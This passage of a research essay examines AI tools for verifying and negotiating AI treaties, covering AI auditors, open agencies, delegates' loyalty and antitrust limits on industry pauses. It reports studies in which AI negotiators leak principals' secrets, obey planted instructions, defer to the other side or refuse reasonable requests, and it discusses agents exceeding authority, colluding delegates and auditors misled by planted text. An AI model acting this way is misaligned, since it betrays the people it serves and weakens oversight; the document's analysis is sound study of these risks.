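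### Oversight for the public

Rivals that use an AI auditor have both agreed to use it, but a government agency may not want the public to check it. A new law may be necessary to make the agency hand over its records.

A modest version would help existing watchdogs read more documents. For example, an AI system could review documents that an agency has withheld from a freedom-of-information request and assess whether the legal exemptions apply. American inspectors general already have access to such documents, so they could try this without new powers. A more ambitious system would continuously compare an institution's records with its public statements, in a sealed environment where no human could read the full set of records. A regulator might use such a system to check whether an AI company's published safety results match its internal ones.

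False alarms damage an institution's reputation. Any large department makes mistakes, and an opponent could use a system that flags them all to make an ordinary department look corrupt. Forethought suggests giving the institution a right to reply, by supplying the system with more data, before anyone publishes an accusation.

Drexler also describes the reverse arrangement, in which a government looks for terrorists without spying on everyone. AI systems would search rich data but report only specific threats, and human investigators could ask a limited number of questions about each case. Strong evidence would allow them to ask more, much as a court can issue a subpoena.

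This seems harder to safeguard than an audit between states. If A changes the audit's rules, B can withdraw from the pause. Citizens can't withdraw if their government quietly raises the number of questions its investigators may ask, so somebody outside the government would have to hold one of the keys.

### Which methods need an AI inspector?

Researchers have proposed many ways to check compliance with an AI treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred measures. In that proposal, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart examined how states could locate each other's AI chips, rule out large training runs and confirm the results of tests on models. They concluded that, with enough political will, states could probably verify many agreements even if they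 needed to do so very soon. But most of the methods they studied need years of research first.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for rules on activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three layers depend on chips or devices attached to them, and the other three on people. The table combines their views on readiness with Scher and Thiergart's.

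| Method | Needs an AI inspector? | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras | No | Possible now, if states allow access |
| Whistleblower programmes | No | Ready, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | No | Simple and familiar, but people may lie undetected |
| National intelligence | No | In use for other weapons, with unclear effectiveness here |
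| Security features inside AI chips | Not necessarily | Unsolved technical problems, and states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Devices that monitor chips' activity or the traffic between them | Not necessarily | Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years |
| Power meters and other sensors | Not necessarily | Unsolved technical problems |
| Confidential review of code, records and models | Yes | Depends on further progress in AI |

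Most of the proposed methods wouldn't need an AI inspector, although AI could help analyse what they collect. The methods that are ready now depend on people, and researchers can't say how well these methods would work.

Several weak methods can still add up to a strong one. Suppose each of six methods has a 20 percent chance of catching a cheat and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm against an honest developer, and any alarm ends the pause. One method alone falls short of the 29 percent detection rate it would need in the pause-or-race game. If the six work independently, together they catch 74 percent of cheats. They also end 26 percent of honest pauses, which raises the required detection rate to 45 percent, but 74 percent is still well above that. But a competent intelligence service hiding a project would try to defeat several methods at once, which would lower the combined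 detection rate.

Chips are the easiest thing to check because they are physical and only a few companies make them. If A has 100,000 chips, it has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose a forbidden run would take 10 million chip-hours, and inspectors can confirm that 70 million went to permitted work. The remaining 2 million are too few for that run. Scher and Thiergart think confirming the work is the hard part, especially if a state wants to disguise it. Sensors that measure only power use probably can't tell one kind of work from another when a state is disguising it.

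Counting chips does much less to stop research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Testing whether an idea still works in a large model takes many more chips, which gives inspectors another chance to detect the work.

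Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to halt dangerous AI development by restricting research as well as chips. Several of the 28 ways Scher lists to check the research rules depend on people, as in the six layers. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, and AI companies could have them too. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

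AI inspectors are most clearly useful for checking compliance without exposing secrets. They could read all of a laboratory's code and research notes, which no team of humans could do, and report only that a certain file contains forbidden research. Software companies already use AI to review code for bugs, and Scher thinks some of these tools could be adapted. But human inspectors would need to know that the review happens every time it should, and that the AI reviewer is competent, hard to manipulate and not working against them.

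AI will probably be doing much of the research by the time any such treaty takes effect. Scher expects this to help inspectors, because people object less to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers. But it would also make secret research harder to find, because software is easy to copy and small models can run on ordinary computers.

All this only partly supports the claim that verification is the bottleneck. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology, so states willing to open their data centres could start counting chips now. An AI auditor could help only if states refuse access because inspectors would learn too much. States may also never use a right to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection at any facility in another member state, but Scher notes that none ever has.

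The technical gaps are still worth closing before anyone needs the results. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that if the US government ever takes over advanced AI development, it should set up a separate project to build verification technology. The government would then have something to offer if it later decided that racing was too dangerous.

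### Who checks the auditor?

To rely on an AI auditor, B has to trust the model, the hardware it runs on and the data A gives it. B could appoint someone to check each of these, but would then have to trust the checker. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

B would be foolish to accept a model that A had trained, since A could have taught it to overlook certain things. Publishing the auditor's software helps, and Rowstron's design requires it, but B still could not tell from the software how the language model would behave. Each side could supply its own auditor. If an alarm from either one ends the pause, B can get out at any time by making its auditor raise one. If both must raise an alarm, A's auditor can protect A by staying silent. As a compromise, humans could investigate when the auditors disagree, but some people would then see the secrets.

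The hardware has the weaknesses of any secure chip, and rivals may not trust each other's suppliers. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides help to guard. Scher and Thiergart also see a use for mutually trusted data centres, where inspectors could rerun part of a rival's declared work, but say these would be hard to set up.

The data may be the hardest part, because A decides what to hand over. Rowstron's system records a digital fingerprint of every file before the audit begins, so A can't alter a file during the audit. But the fingerprints don't show that A handed over its real files, or all of them. An auditor that sees only A's files therefore needs somebody to count A's chips and somebody else to look for data centres that A never declared.

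A might also plant text in its files to mislead the auditor. Rowstron admits that his system can't prevent this. The system keeps a signed record of what the auditor read, which could later prove the deception in court, but the full record stays encrypted and only A can unlock it. A court could order a company to unlock the record, but no court can reliably compel a state to do so.

B doesn't need complete trust in the auditor, but it does need other checks, because A knows whether it has corrupted the auditor. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A has done so, and an honest auditor would catch 80 percent of cheating. B should then expect a detection rate of 40 percent, which is above the 25 percent threshold. But if A has corrupted the auditor, it faces no risk from the audit and will cheat unless checks it hasn't corrupted deter it. This is a strong reason to keep human inspectors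 and whistleblowers even after AI auditors become very good.

### Publishing the research instead

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed giving up most of the secrets. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin.

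Under the plan's "total research transparency", the public could see nearly all AI research, including code, algorithms and experiments. Model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) and some training data would stay inside the data centres. The data centres would limit outgoing information to about one megabyte per second to make the weights hard to steal. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on the newest models.

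This would avoid much of the trouble with auditors. B would no longer have to agree on questions in advance, or trust an AI system to interpret A's code, because its own experts could read the code. Thousands of outside researchers could read it too, and might notice problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Developers would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if their rivals could use them immediately.

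Under total transparency, AI companies would lose some of their most valuable property, and the United States would give up part of its lead over China. Open research would also help anyone running a secret project. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that about 67 percent of new algorithmic progress would leak to such projects.

The project also considered keeping researchers and auditors inside a secure boundary and letting only approved reports out. It estimated the leak at about 47 percent, mainly because researchers who go home can remember what they learned. Preventing them from leaving or communicating at all would cut the leak to about 14 percent, but outsiders would then have to trust the people inside. The project favors total transparency on the grounds that bad government regulation of AI is a greater concern than secret laboratories.

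In the pause-or-race game, openness could raise or lower the payoff from racing alone. A developer that raced in an open data centre would gain little, since everyone could copy its work. But a state with a hidden data centre would benefit from everyone else's published research without publishing its own, so finding hidden chips would matter even more.

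## Can AI that is able enough for this work be trusted with it?

An AI inspector that reads all of a laboratory's code has to understand it almost as well as the programmers who wrote it, or they could make a forbidden experiment look harmless. An AI delegate that finds a treaty others have missed has to be able to work out what ministers want, what they would settle for and how they react to pressure. Those abilities would also help anyone trying to manipulate a government. A system without them is easier to trust, but it may add little to what two governments with hundreds of officials can already do.

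### Can a weak system change anything important?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no weak AI system can remove the danger from strong ones. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes the central passage.

Yudkowsky argues that if one developer builds a safe AI system and stops there, a careless developer may build a dangerous one some months later, so somebody has to prevent everyone else from doing so. People can't do this themselves, because similarly powerful groups would resist. An AI system would therefore have to do something that people don't know how to do, such as destroying the world's AI chips. Writers on AI risk call such a decisive step a pivotal act, and Yudkowsky concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason couldn't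 perform one. He dismissed the idea of using GPT-4 to improve public debate, because it might be welcome but would not stop the next developer. The same objection seems to apply to a program that helps diplomats draft a treaty.

Critch agrees that nobody will find a weak pivotal act, but thinks it would be a mistake for any single institution to attempt a strong one. In an earlier essay, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he considers a company that plans to shut down its rivals by force once it has the technology. It would have to hire people who accept such a plan, and they might not trust each other. Rivals would hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and safety, and race harder. Critch also thinks the company would have a better option, because well before it had AI that powerful, it would probably have weaker systems that could startle influential outsiders, who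 might then help to regulate the technology.

He wants many states and companies to each carry out part of the change. His example is a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. One country might design the devices while others install them on their territory. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this was just as frightening as his own example, only vaguer. He asked who would control the devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. Another reader doubted that the network would be secure, because software complicated enough to recognise rogue AI is probably complicated enough to be hacked.

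Critch asked readers not to judge the example on its details, but Yudkowsky's question applies to any treaty that needs everyone's compliance. Spreading the work among many parties makes it less alarming to those who take part, but not to those who refuse.

### States can supply the force

A reader of Critch's earlier essay suggested that a plan with more technical ability needs less political ability, and vice versa. Coordination tools rely heavily on political ability. Governments can already close data centres, block chip exports and arrest people who break the law, so an AI system that helps them agree to do these things doesn't need the power to do them itself.

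A small improvement can also be enough if the parties are close to an agreement. In the pause-or-race game, raising the detection rate from 20 to 30 percent removes the gain from cheating, but it would not do so if racing alone were worth 100. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore more convincing when the parties are far apart than when they lack only one piece of evidence or one workable clause.

The work may call for a very capable system. If AI does most of a laboratory's research, an AI inspector has to keep up with it and may need to be about as capable as the systems it inspects. Human control over the decision can also become a formality. Officials can read a treaty that covers 20 issues, but they can't compare it with the trillions of other possible packages. If only the AI system can do that, officials are choosing from the packages it shows them.

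### Drexler's services and open agencies

Drexler (2018) argues that a system can be very capable without pursuing goals of its own. His talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, whose ideas he published as a long report the next year, describes advanced AI as a growing range of services, each of which completes a task in bounded time with bounded resources. An ideal translation system, for example, might know more than any human about history, chemistry and people's motives, but it would only translate text.

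Some services, such as self-driving cars, would still be agents because they have to make decisions, but their tasks would be bounded too. For important decisions, Drexler expects leaders to ask for options. A military commander could request several plans that strike different balances between damage to the enemy, civilian deaths and foreign opinion, and then pick one. Drexler thinks leaders will not want a machine to guess their preferences, because that would mean giving up power.

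In a later essay, Drexler calls this kind of arrangement an open agency. Several models propose different plans, and other systems criticise and compare them. People use these comparisons to choose a plan. Separate systems then carry it out in small steps, with a budget and a schedule, while others monitor the results. He stresses that a very capable model could fill any of these roles. Safety comes from the limits on each task and from plans that people can read before anyone acts on them.

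When Drexler wrote the essay, he could describe large language models as systems that do not seek goals. Companies have since built agents out of them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists several agents that phone businesses or dispute bills for customers, including one from Pine AI, where Li works. Customers evidently like to hand over a whole task, and governments may too.

Drexler also concedes that keeping other people's dangerous systems in check "may require a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve". That is awkward here, because states would be using open agencies to achieve that coordination.

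### Who proposes, who checks and who signs?

Suppose state A wants to negotiate the treaty on compute limits and inspections with an open agency. It could divide the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Three AI models from different developers | They know A's priorities but can't contact B |
| Criticising | Other AI models and A's own experts | They look for loopholes and missing options but can't change a draft |
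| Choosing | A's ministers | They can pick a draft, ask for more or break off the talks |
| Sending | A simple program | It sends only text that the ministers have approved |
| Monitoring | A separate AI system and human staff | They compare every message with the ministers' instructions |
| Signing | A's head of government, with the legislature's consent if the law requires it | They can still refuse |

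No AI system here can both propose a deal and accept it, so a faulty proposer can waste A's time but can't commit A to a deal. The critics don't need to be more capable than the proposers, as long as they make different mistakes.

The arrangement is slow, though. If the talks take 40 exchanges and A's ministers need two days to approve each message, A's approvals alone add 80 days. A government in a hurry would probably let its AI delegate accept any offer above a certain value without asking. Within that range, the delegate would be an ordinary agent bargaining by itself. A would also have to give its secrets to more systems, any of which could leak them.

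Drexler is probably right that leaders will want to keep final approval. But they already leave most of the details to their staff, and they may be just as willing to leave them to software. How current AI systems behave when they negotiate therefore matters a lot.

### Whom does the delegate serve?

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) as negotiators in everyday disputes over things like refunds, medical bills and deposits. The results cover 1,435 scenarios. Each model had a limit it should not go beyond, some private facts, and a way to ask its principal (the party it represented) for permission. Liu borrowed the standard of success from the law on human agents. The model had to reach an acceptable deal if one existed, walk away if none did, keep its principal's confidences, and stay within its authority.

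The best model managed this 75 percent of the time and the worst 6 percent. The models broke at least one duty to the principal in 48 percent of the agreements they reached. Depending on the model, the delegate revealed its principal's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations.

A negotiator that reveals its limit can lose everything it stood to gain from a deal. A simple rule-based program that Liu wrote for comparison captured 70 percent of the available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence revealing the program's limit, the gain fell to zero, because the other side offered exactly that amount and refused to change its offer. This opponent was harsher than current AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit what they learn, but a foreign ministry would probably exploit it.

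Liu switched off or reduced the models' step-by-step reasoning, so they might have done better at higher reasoning settings. Larger models in a family tended to be more faithful, but the trend was not statistically significant. Liu tried extra instructions and a software guard on one model, and neither helped much. Models from the leading companies make similar mistakes. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental.

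Forethought worried that a delegate might flatter its principal instead of serving the principal's deeper interests. So far, there is better evidence of delegates pleasing the other side. Li and Shi attribute this to training on human feedback, which teaches models to defer to whoever is speaking. In their example, an agent is selling a car for an owner who would accept $12,000 but wants to keep that figure secret. The buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent reveals it. When the buyer then offers $11,500, the agent agrees and adds that the owner seems keen to sell.

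The same habit could affect the delegate's reports to its own side. A minister who is sure the rival will give in might ask the delegate whether it agrees and get the answer he hoped for. He might not find out later that the answer was wrong. Liu cites trials at Anthropic in which AI agents traded on behalf of employees. Better models got better prices, but the employees did not notice the difference.

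Making a delegate more guarded can also make it less helpful to its principal. Li and Shi ran 13 leading models through negotiations and other tasks involving an outsider. Nine models failed their principals in fewer than 20 percent of cases. Three others hardly ever leaked secrets but failed in more than half of cases, nearly always because they refused reasonable requests from their own principal, such as summarising the principal's notes. Li and Shi's best set of instructions and their training method changed the balance between guardedness and helpfulness, but neither eliminated the trade-off. An extremely cautious treaty delegate would keep every secret but might be useless to the officials it worked for.

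### One model on every side

Only a few companies make the most capable models, so both delegates and the mediator might run on the same one. Suppose a model overlooks 10 percent of dangerous loopholes in treaties. If three unrelated systems read each draft, all three will miss one loophole in 1,000. If the three are copies that make the same mistakes, they will all miss 100 in 1,000. Even if only half of each system's mistakes have a common cause, all three will miss about 50 in 1,000.

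Biases that AI models share are harder to notice than mistakes they share. If the mediator slightly favours one side's idea of a fair inspection, a delegate based on the same model will probably find the proposal fair too. The party it represents would then take the delegate's view as independent confirmation that the proposal is fair.

In Li and Shi's results, whether a model refused too often depended on the release and not on the developer. Qwen3-32B, for instance, was among the nine better models, while the newer Qwen3.5-27B was among the three that refused too often. This suggests that shared failings are a greater worry among delegates that run on the same release than among those that only come from the same company. An update during the talks could also change how a delegate behaves.

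Using different developers' models helps, but it doesn't guarantee independent judgement. When Li and Shi had three models from two developers judge 60 transcripts, the models agreed on every one. They had picked transcripts with clear answers, so the models were probably right. If all three models also agreed about a disputed clause, it would be hard to tell whether they were right or had learned the same bias from similar training data.

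The United States and China would presumably each use their own models, which would make the two delegates less alike. They would still have to find a mediator that neither had built, or each run their own and compare the results. They could also have an older, cheaper model read the same papers and ask people to investigate any disagreement.

### Messages that give orders

Language models read instructions and information as the same kind of text, so a hostile party can hide an instruction in a document, and a negotiator can't refuse to read the other side's documents. In Liu's tests, the other side planted instructions in some of its messages, telling the AI delegate to reveal identity details or accept an offer. Depending on the model, delegates obeyed in 5 to 57 percent of the negotiations with planted instructions. No other tactic worked better on average, though for 9 of the 17 models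 some other tactic did.

Even the lowest of those rates would be too high for a treaty. If a delegate obeys one hostile message in 20 and the other side sends 40, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will work.

Ordinary lies can manipulate an AI too. *Loyal Agents* describes GPT-5.5 changing its financial advice after reading invented endorsements and false claims of urgency, although it had information about how much cash the user could spare. A rival could try something similar with forged expert opinions about a treaty.

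Dividing the work would reduce the risk from planted instructions. One system, with no access to secrets, could read the other side's messages and pass on only the figure offered on each issue. A planted command would not fit into a list of numbers. But much diplomacy depends on hints, explanations and exact wording, and the system that handles those still has to read the full text.

### Delegates that side with each other

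Delegates could also work together at their principals' expense, even without planning it. If the developers of both delegates rewarded them in training for reaching agreements, both may prefer a bad deal to no deal, even though both governments would rather walk away. Each delegate would recommend the deal, and each government would hear that the other side's delegate had recommended it too.

A more serious possibility is that two delegates running on the same model could cooperate for purposes of their own, if they had any. In the theory of conditional programs, programs that can read or simulate each other can cooperate without a court or a shared history. The two governments want this ability when it makes their promises credible. But a treaty on AI development would give the delegates an unusual conflict of interest, because its terms would decide how closely people monitor AI systems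 and whether anyone may train more powerful ones.

Hammond and colleagues listed collusion among the main risks from groups of AI agents. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their authority during tests and broken into other organisations' computers. In one case, hundreds of agents worked together. Those agents all came from one developer, so the case is only weak evidence about what the delegates of two rival states would do. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that instructions alone will keep agents within their separate roles.

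An open agency offers some protection, since a proposer that can't contact the other side can't easily conspire with it. The mediator is the weak point, because it has to communicate with both delegates. Governments could keep a full record of those exchanges and have people read samples, but agents that understood each other well might agree on something without stating it.

### Useful and still controllable

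The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks there will probably be a period when AI systems can help greatly with safety and people can still control them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the sequel to his 2025 essay *AI for AI Safety*, he worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces still more capable AI. He thinks safety work done only by humans would probably be too slow to keep up, so he wants AI to do much of it.

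Carlsmith expects any system capable of escaping human control to also be capable of expert safety research, partly because it would eventually need to control its own successors. So someone will probably have systems that could do this research before anyone loses control, but they may still fail to get good work out of them, especially where people can't tell good work from bad. He is most hopeful about research that experiments or mathematical proofs can check, and less hopeful about conceptual work, where people can do little to check an answer except think about it.

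Coordination work also includes some tasks that are easy to check and others that are hard to check. Inspectors can test an AI auditor by planting a forbidden file in a test laboratory and seeing whether the auditor finds it, but no experiment can show whether a treaty will still suit both sides in ten years. An AI mediator could therefore learn to propose treaties that look good to the officials who grade them but aren't, and everyone might find this out too late.

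By this standard, the useful period seems to have begun for limited tasks. AI can already help groups find common wording, and some models find trades that business students miss. Liu's results suggest that open-weight models, at least, are not ready to bargain for a state without close supervision. The break-ins show that developers did not always keep their agents within bounds, even in tests. But the developers could still stop the agents afterwards, so the period has not ended in Carlsmith's sense.

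A treaty tool could also use an older model. If that model were cut off from the internet and limited to drafting, it could remain safe to use long after the most advanced systems had become hard to control. But if state B brings a newer delegate, state A may do worse with an older one, as the employees with weaker agents did in Anthropic's trials. The two states might first have to agree on which models to use.

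Carlsmith thinks it is extremely important to slow the development of more capable AI, because even excellent automated research takes time. He also worries about how hard a long global pause would be to achieve. Coordination tools could make a pause easier to achieve, but only if somebody builds them early enough and assigns computing power to them. According to 80,000 Hours' notes to an interview recorded in October 2025, AI companies said they would redirect AI labour to safety and security when the critical period came. None had said how much, and competition could make it very hard for them to follow through. Tools for treaties would have to compete for a share of whatever labour the companies did redirect.

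## Could better coordination do harm?

Even if every AI delegate were loyal to its principal and every mediator kept the parties' secrets, the tools could still do harm, because an agreement often affects people who had no part in making it.

Suppose two firms make a secret deal that gives each of them 5 units of value and takes 20 from their customers. A mediator that serves both firms should find and recommend the deal because it is a Pareto improvement for them, even though it produces a net loss of 10 when the customers are included.

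In Coase's account, the customers could pay the firms not to make the deal. If they paid each firm 6, the firms would do better than with the deal and the customers would lose 12 instead of 20. But this would reward firms for thinking up harmful deals. The customers would also have to know about the deal and organise against it. If there are 1,000 of them, each loses only 0.02 from the deal, so each has little reason to make the effort.

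### Cartels, coups and crime

Forethought warns that AI companies could use coordination tools to collude against the rest of society. Like parties to a treaty, members of a cartel have to agree on terms, monitor each other and resist the temptation to cheat. The pause-or-race table also describes a cartel if "pause" means charging a high price and "race" means undercutting the other seller. An auditor that catches a quarter of all cheating removes the gain from breaking a pause, and it would also remove the gain from undercutting a cartel's price. Customers currently benefit from sellers' mistrust because it makes high prices harder to maintain.

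Forethought also fears that a small group could use the tools to plot a coup. Plotters risk exposure whenever they approach a potential ally. If they need 20 officers, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting them, they have a 36 percent chance of approaching all 20 without anyone reporting them. A networking tool with access to everyone's private wishes could introduce only people who wanted the same thing. That might cut the risk to 0.5 percent per officer, which would raise the plotters' chance to 90 percent.

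Criminals, like states, can't take a broken promise to court. An AI system that holds deposits and settles disputes could therefore help both. Honest businesses would gain less because they already have courts.

The remaining worry is that these tools could weaken the role of reputation. People behave well partly because others hear about it when they don't. If an automated deposit protects you from a dishonest trading partner, you no longer need to care about that person's reputation. This makes trade easier, but dishonest people then lose less by being dishonest, including in the many situations that no contract covers. Forethought thinks this could make people more selfish. That seems plausible, but more speculative than the worry about cartels, which already exist.

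### What secrecy hides

An AI mediator that keeps secrets and an AI auditor that deletes what it has read would be as useful to a cartel as to rival states. Competition authorities often learn of cartels from members who confess in return for leniency, or from undeleted messages. A cartel that used an AI mediator might leave no messages, and it would need to involve fewer employees who could later testify.

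A commenter on Forethought's newsletter thought the proposals underrated this risk, and asked who would control the systems everyone used to make deals. One answer is to let a court open the records when it suspects a crime. This could work for companies in one country. But no state would tell its secrets to a mediator whose records a foreign court could open, so treaty tools and commercial tools may need different rules.

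Networking tools have a similar problem. Governments and companies can use the tools for surveillance if many people can see what users privately want, but criminals can find each other unobserved if nobody can. Forethought suggests filtering who sees what, but says it is unsure how best to handle this.

### Prices that rise without a deal

Sellers may be able to keep prices high without an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which each seller used a simple program that learned prices by trial and error. The programs could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Two sellers earned roughly 85 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned. Three sellers earned 64 percent, and four earned 56 percent.

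The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. But learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds on average, and few real markets stay the same for that long.

Language models need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave pricing agents built on GPT-4, now an old model, 300 rounds in a similar simulated market. The instructions told the agents to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level. Prices were sensitive to small changes in wording. They were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a rival usually sells more. An AI delegate that tries to do well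 for its principal might therefore harm customers without anyone intending it.

American law may not reach such cases. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two federal appeals courts have held that a price-fixing claim can go ahead if a pricing tool pools competitors' non-public information, but fails if the tool uses each client's data separately. The programs in both experiments seem to be of the second kind. European enforcers have more room to act, because they can pursue coordinated conduct or exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement.

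Antitrust authorities are active where competitors share data. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit revived claims over shared pricing software, and that the Justice Department proposed another settlement in its case over RealPage's rent-setting software. An AI mediator that receives two companies' secrets and proposes terms also pools non-public information. Companies that use one to negotiate anything close to prices or output would be taking a legal risk, however well it protects their secrets.

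### When AI developers agree to slow down

An agreement among AI developers to slow down could protect the public, enrich the developers, or both. In the United States, it would come under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually among these. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause the same way.

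Even a court that weighed the benefits might refuse to count safety as one of them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the market. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court, since plaintiffs can claim triple damages and the case could last for years.

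Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers pause whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models. Felstead's analysis suggests that the legal risk depends heavily on how developers arrange these pauses.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
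| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate | One developer's failed test still stops another's work |
| The developers sign a joint agreement | High | The promises and checks that make the pause work are also evidence of an illegal agreement |
| A law orders developers to stop at set thresholds | Largely removed | A legislature has to pass it |

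Verification tools would help most with the joint agreement, which carries the greatest legal risk.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the four subscribers who sued over the alleged slowdown deal accept that AI should slow down for safety but object to the companies arranging it privately. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as saying that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Public agreements are safer for outsiders than secret ones, but they give plaintiffs more to quote, so companies have an incentive to keep them secret.

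Officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies that want both new regulation and an exemption set off "all of my alarm bells" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He suspects them of trying to keep newcomers out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Senators still tried to add a narrow exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

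Developers can still cooperate a good deal under existing antitrust law. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that this could be a model for sharing information about dangerous flaws in AI systems, but that agreements on release dates or the pace of development are harder to defend. The agencies could issue guidance on which kinds of cooperation are allowed, though this would not stop private lawsuits. In July 2026 they were revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Developers can also ask an agency about a particular plan, but according to Just Security the answer often takes months.

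In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which reports the views of a panel of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because competition agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to do so.

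An agreement among AI developers to slow down could help or harm the public, and its legal form doesn't show which. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, recalls that the European Union fined carmakers for agreeing not to clean their exhaust any better than the law required. The carmakers held back a technology that protected people, whereas AI developers would hold back one that may endanger them. If a slowdown costs subscribers 20 and reduces the danger to the public by an amount worth 50, people outside the companies gain 30. If the reduction is worth only 5, they lose 15. Developers would describe both slowdowns as safety measures, so someone else has to estimate the benefit.

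Some cooperation serves both public safety and the commercial interests of the companies involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This may keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and it also protects the three companies from cheaper rivals.

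### Would the public gain more than the plotters?

Forethought replies that better coordination would also help people resist cartels and coups. Small groups with clear interests already find each other fairly easily, so easier coordination could help a million subscribers more than four chief executives who can already meet for dinner. In the example of the two firms, the 1,000 customers could act together if joining a campaign cost each less than 0.02. Dictators have long tried to stop their subjects from meeting, and a networking tool that helps plotters find sympathetic officers could also help dissidents find each other.

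This reply is more convincing for facilitation tools than for confidential auditors. Large groups have trouble coordinating mainly because of their size, since nobody can listen to a million people, and a facilitation tool solves that problem. Small groups of plotters have more trouble trusting each other and avoiding exposure, and a confidential auditor solves those problems.

Forethought also argues that coordination tools are so useful that somebody will almost certainly build them. By starting early, careful builders could influence which versions spread and how seriously people take the dangers. But Forethought expects the market to neglect confidential monitoring. If nobody else would build it for years, its builders can't excuse the harm it does by saying that someone else would soon have built it anyway. This weakens the case for rushing to build the tool that treaties may need most,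 which cartels could also use.

### Who can afford a good delegate?

Even honest bargaining can leave people worse off if the other side has better tools. Forethought warns that AI negotiation and arbitration could use a lot of computing power, and so mainly help the wealthy. Suppose a company has 10,000 customer disputes a year, and a better AI delegate would win it an extra $50 in each. The company could profitably spend up to $500,000 a year on the delegate, while each customer couldn't sensibly spend more than the $50 at stake.

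The customers could share a delegate, which would give them the same budget as the company. A consumer group or a government could also provide one. But people with weak delegates may never ask for better ones because, like the employees in Anthropic's trials, they may not realise what they are losing.

States would have a similar problem. A country without advanced AI might have to rent its delegate from a company in the country it was negotiating with. A neutral mediator could run both delegates and give them the same model and equal computing power, but the stronger state would have little reason to agree to this.

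### What "defence-favoured" would have to mean

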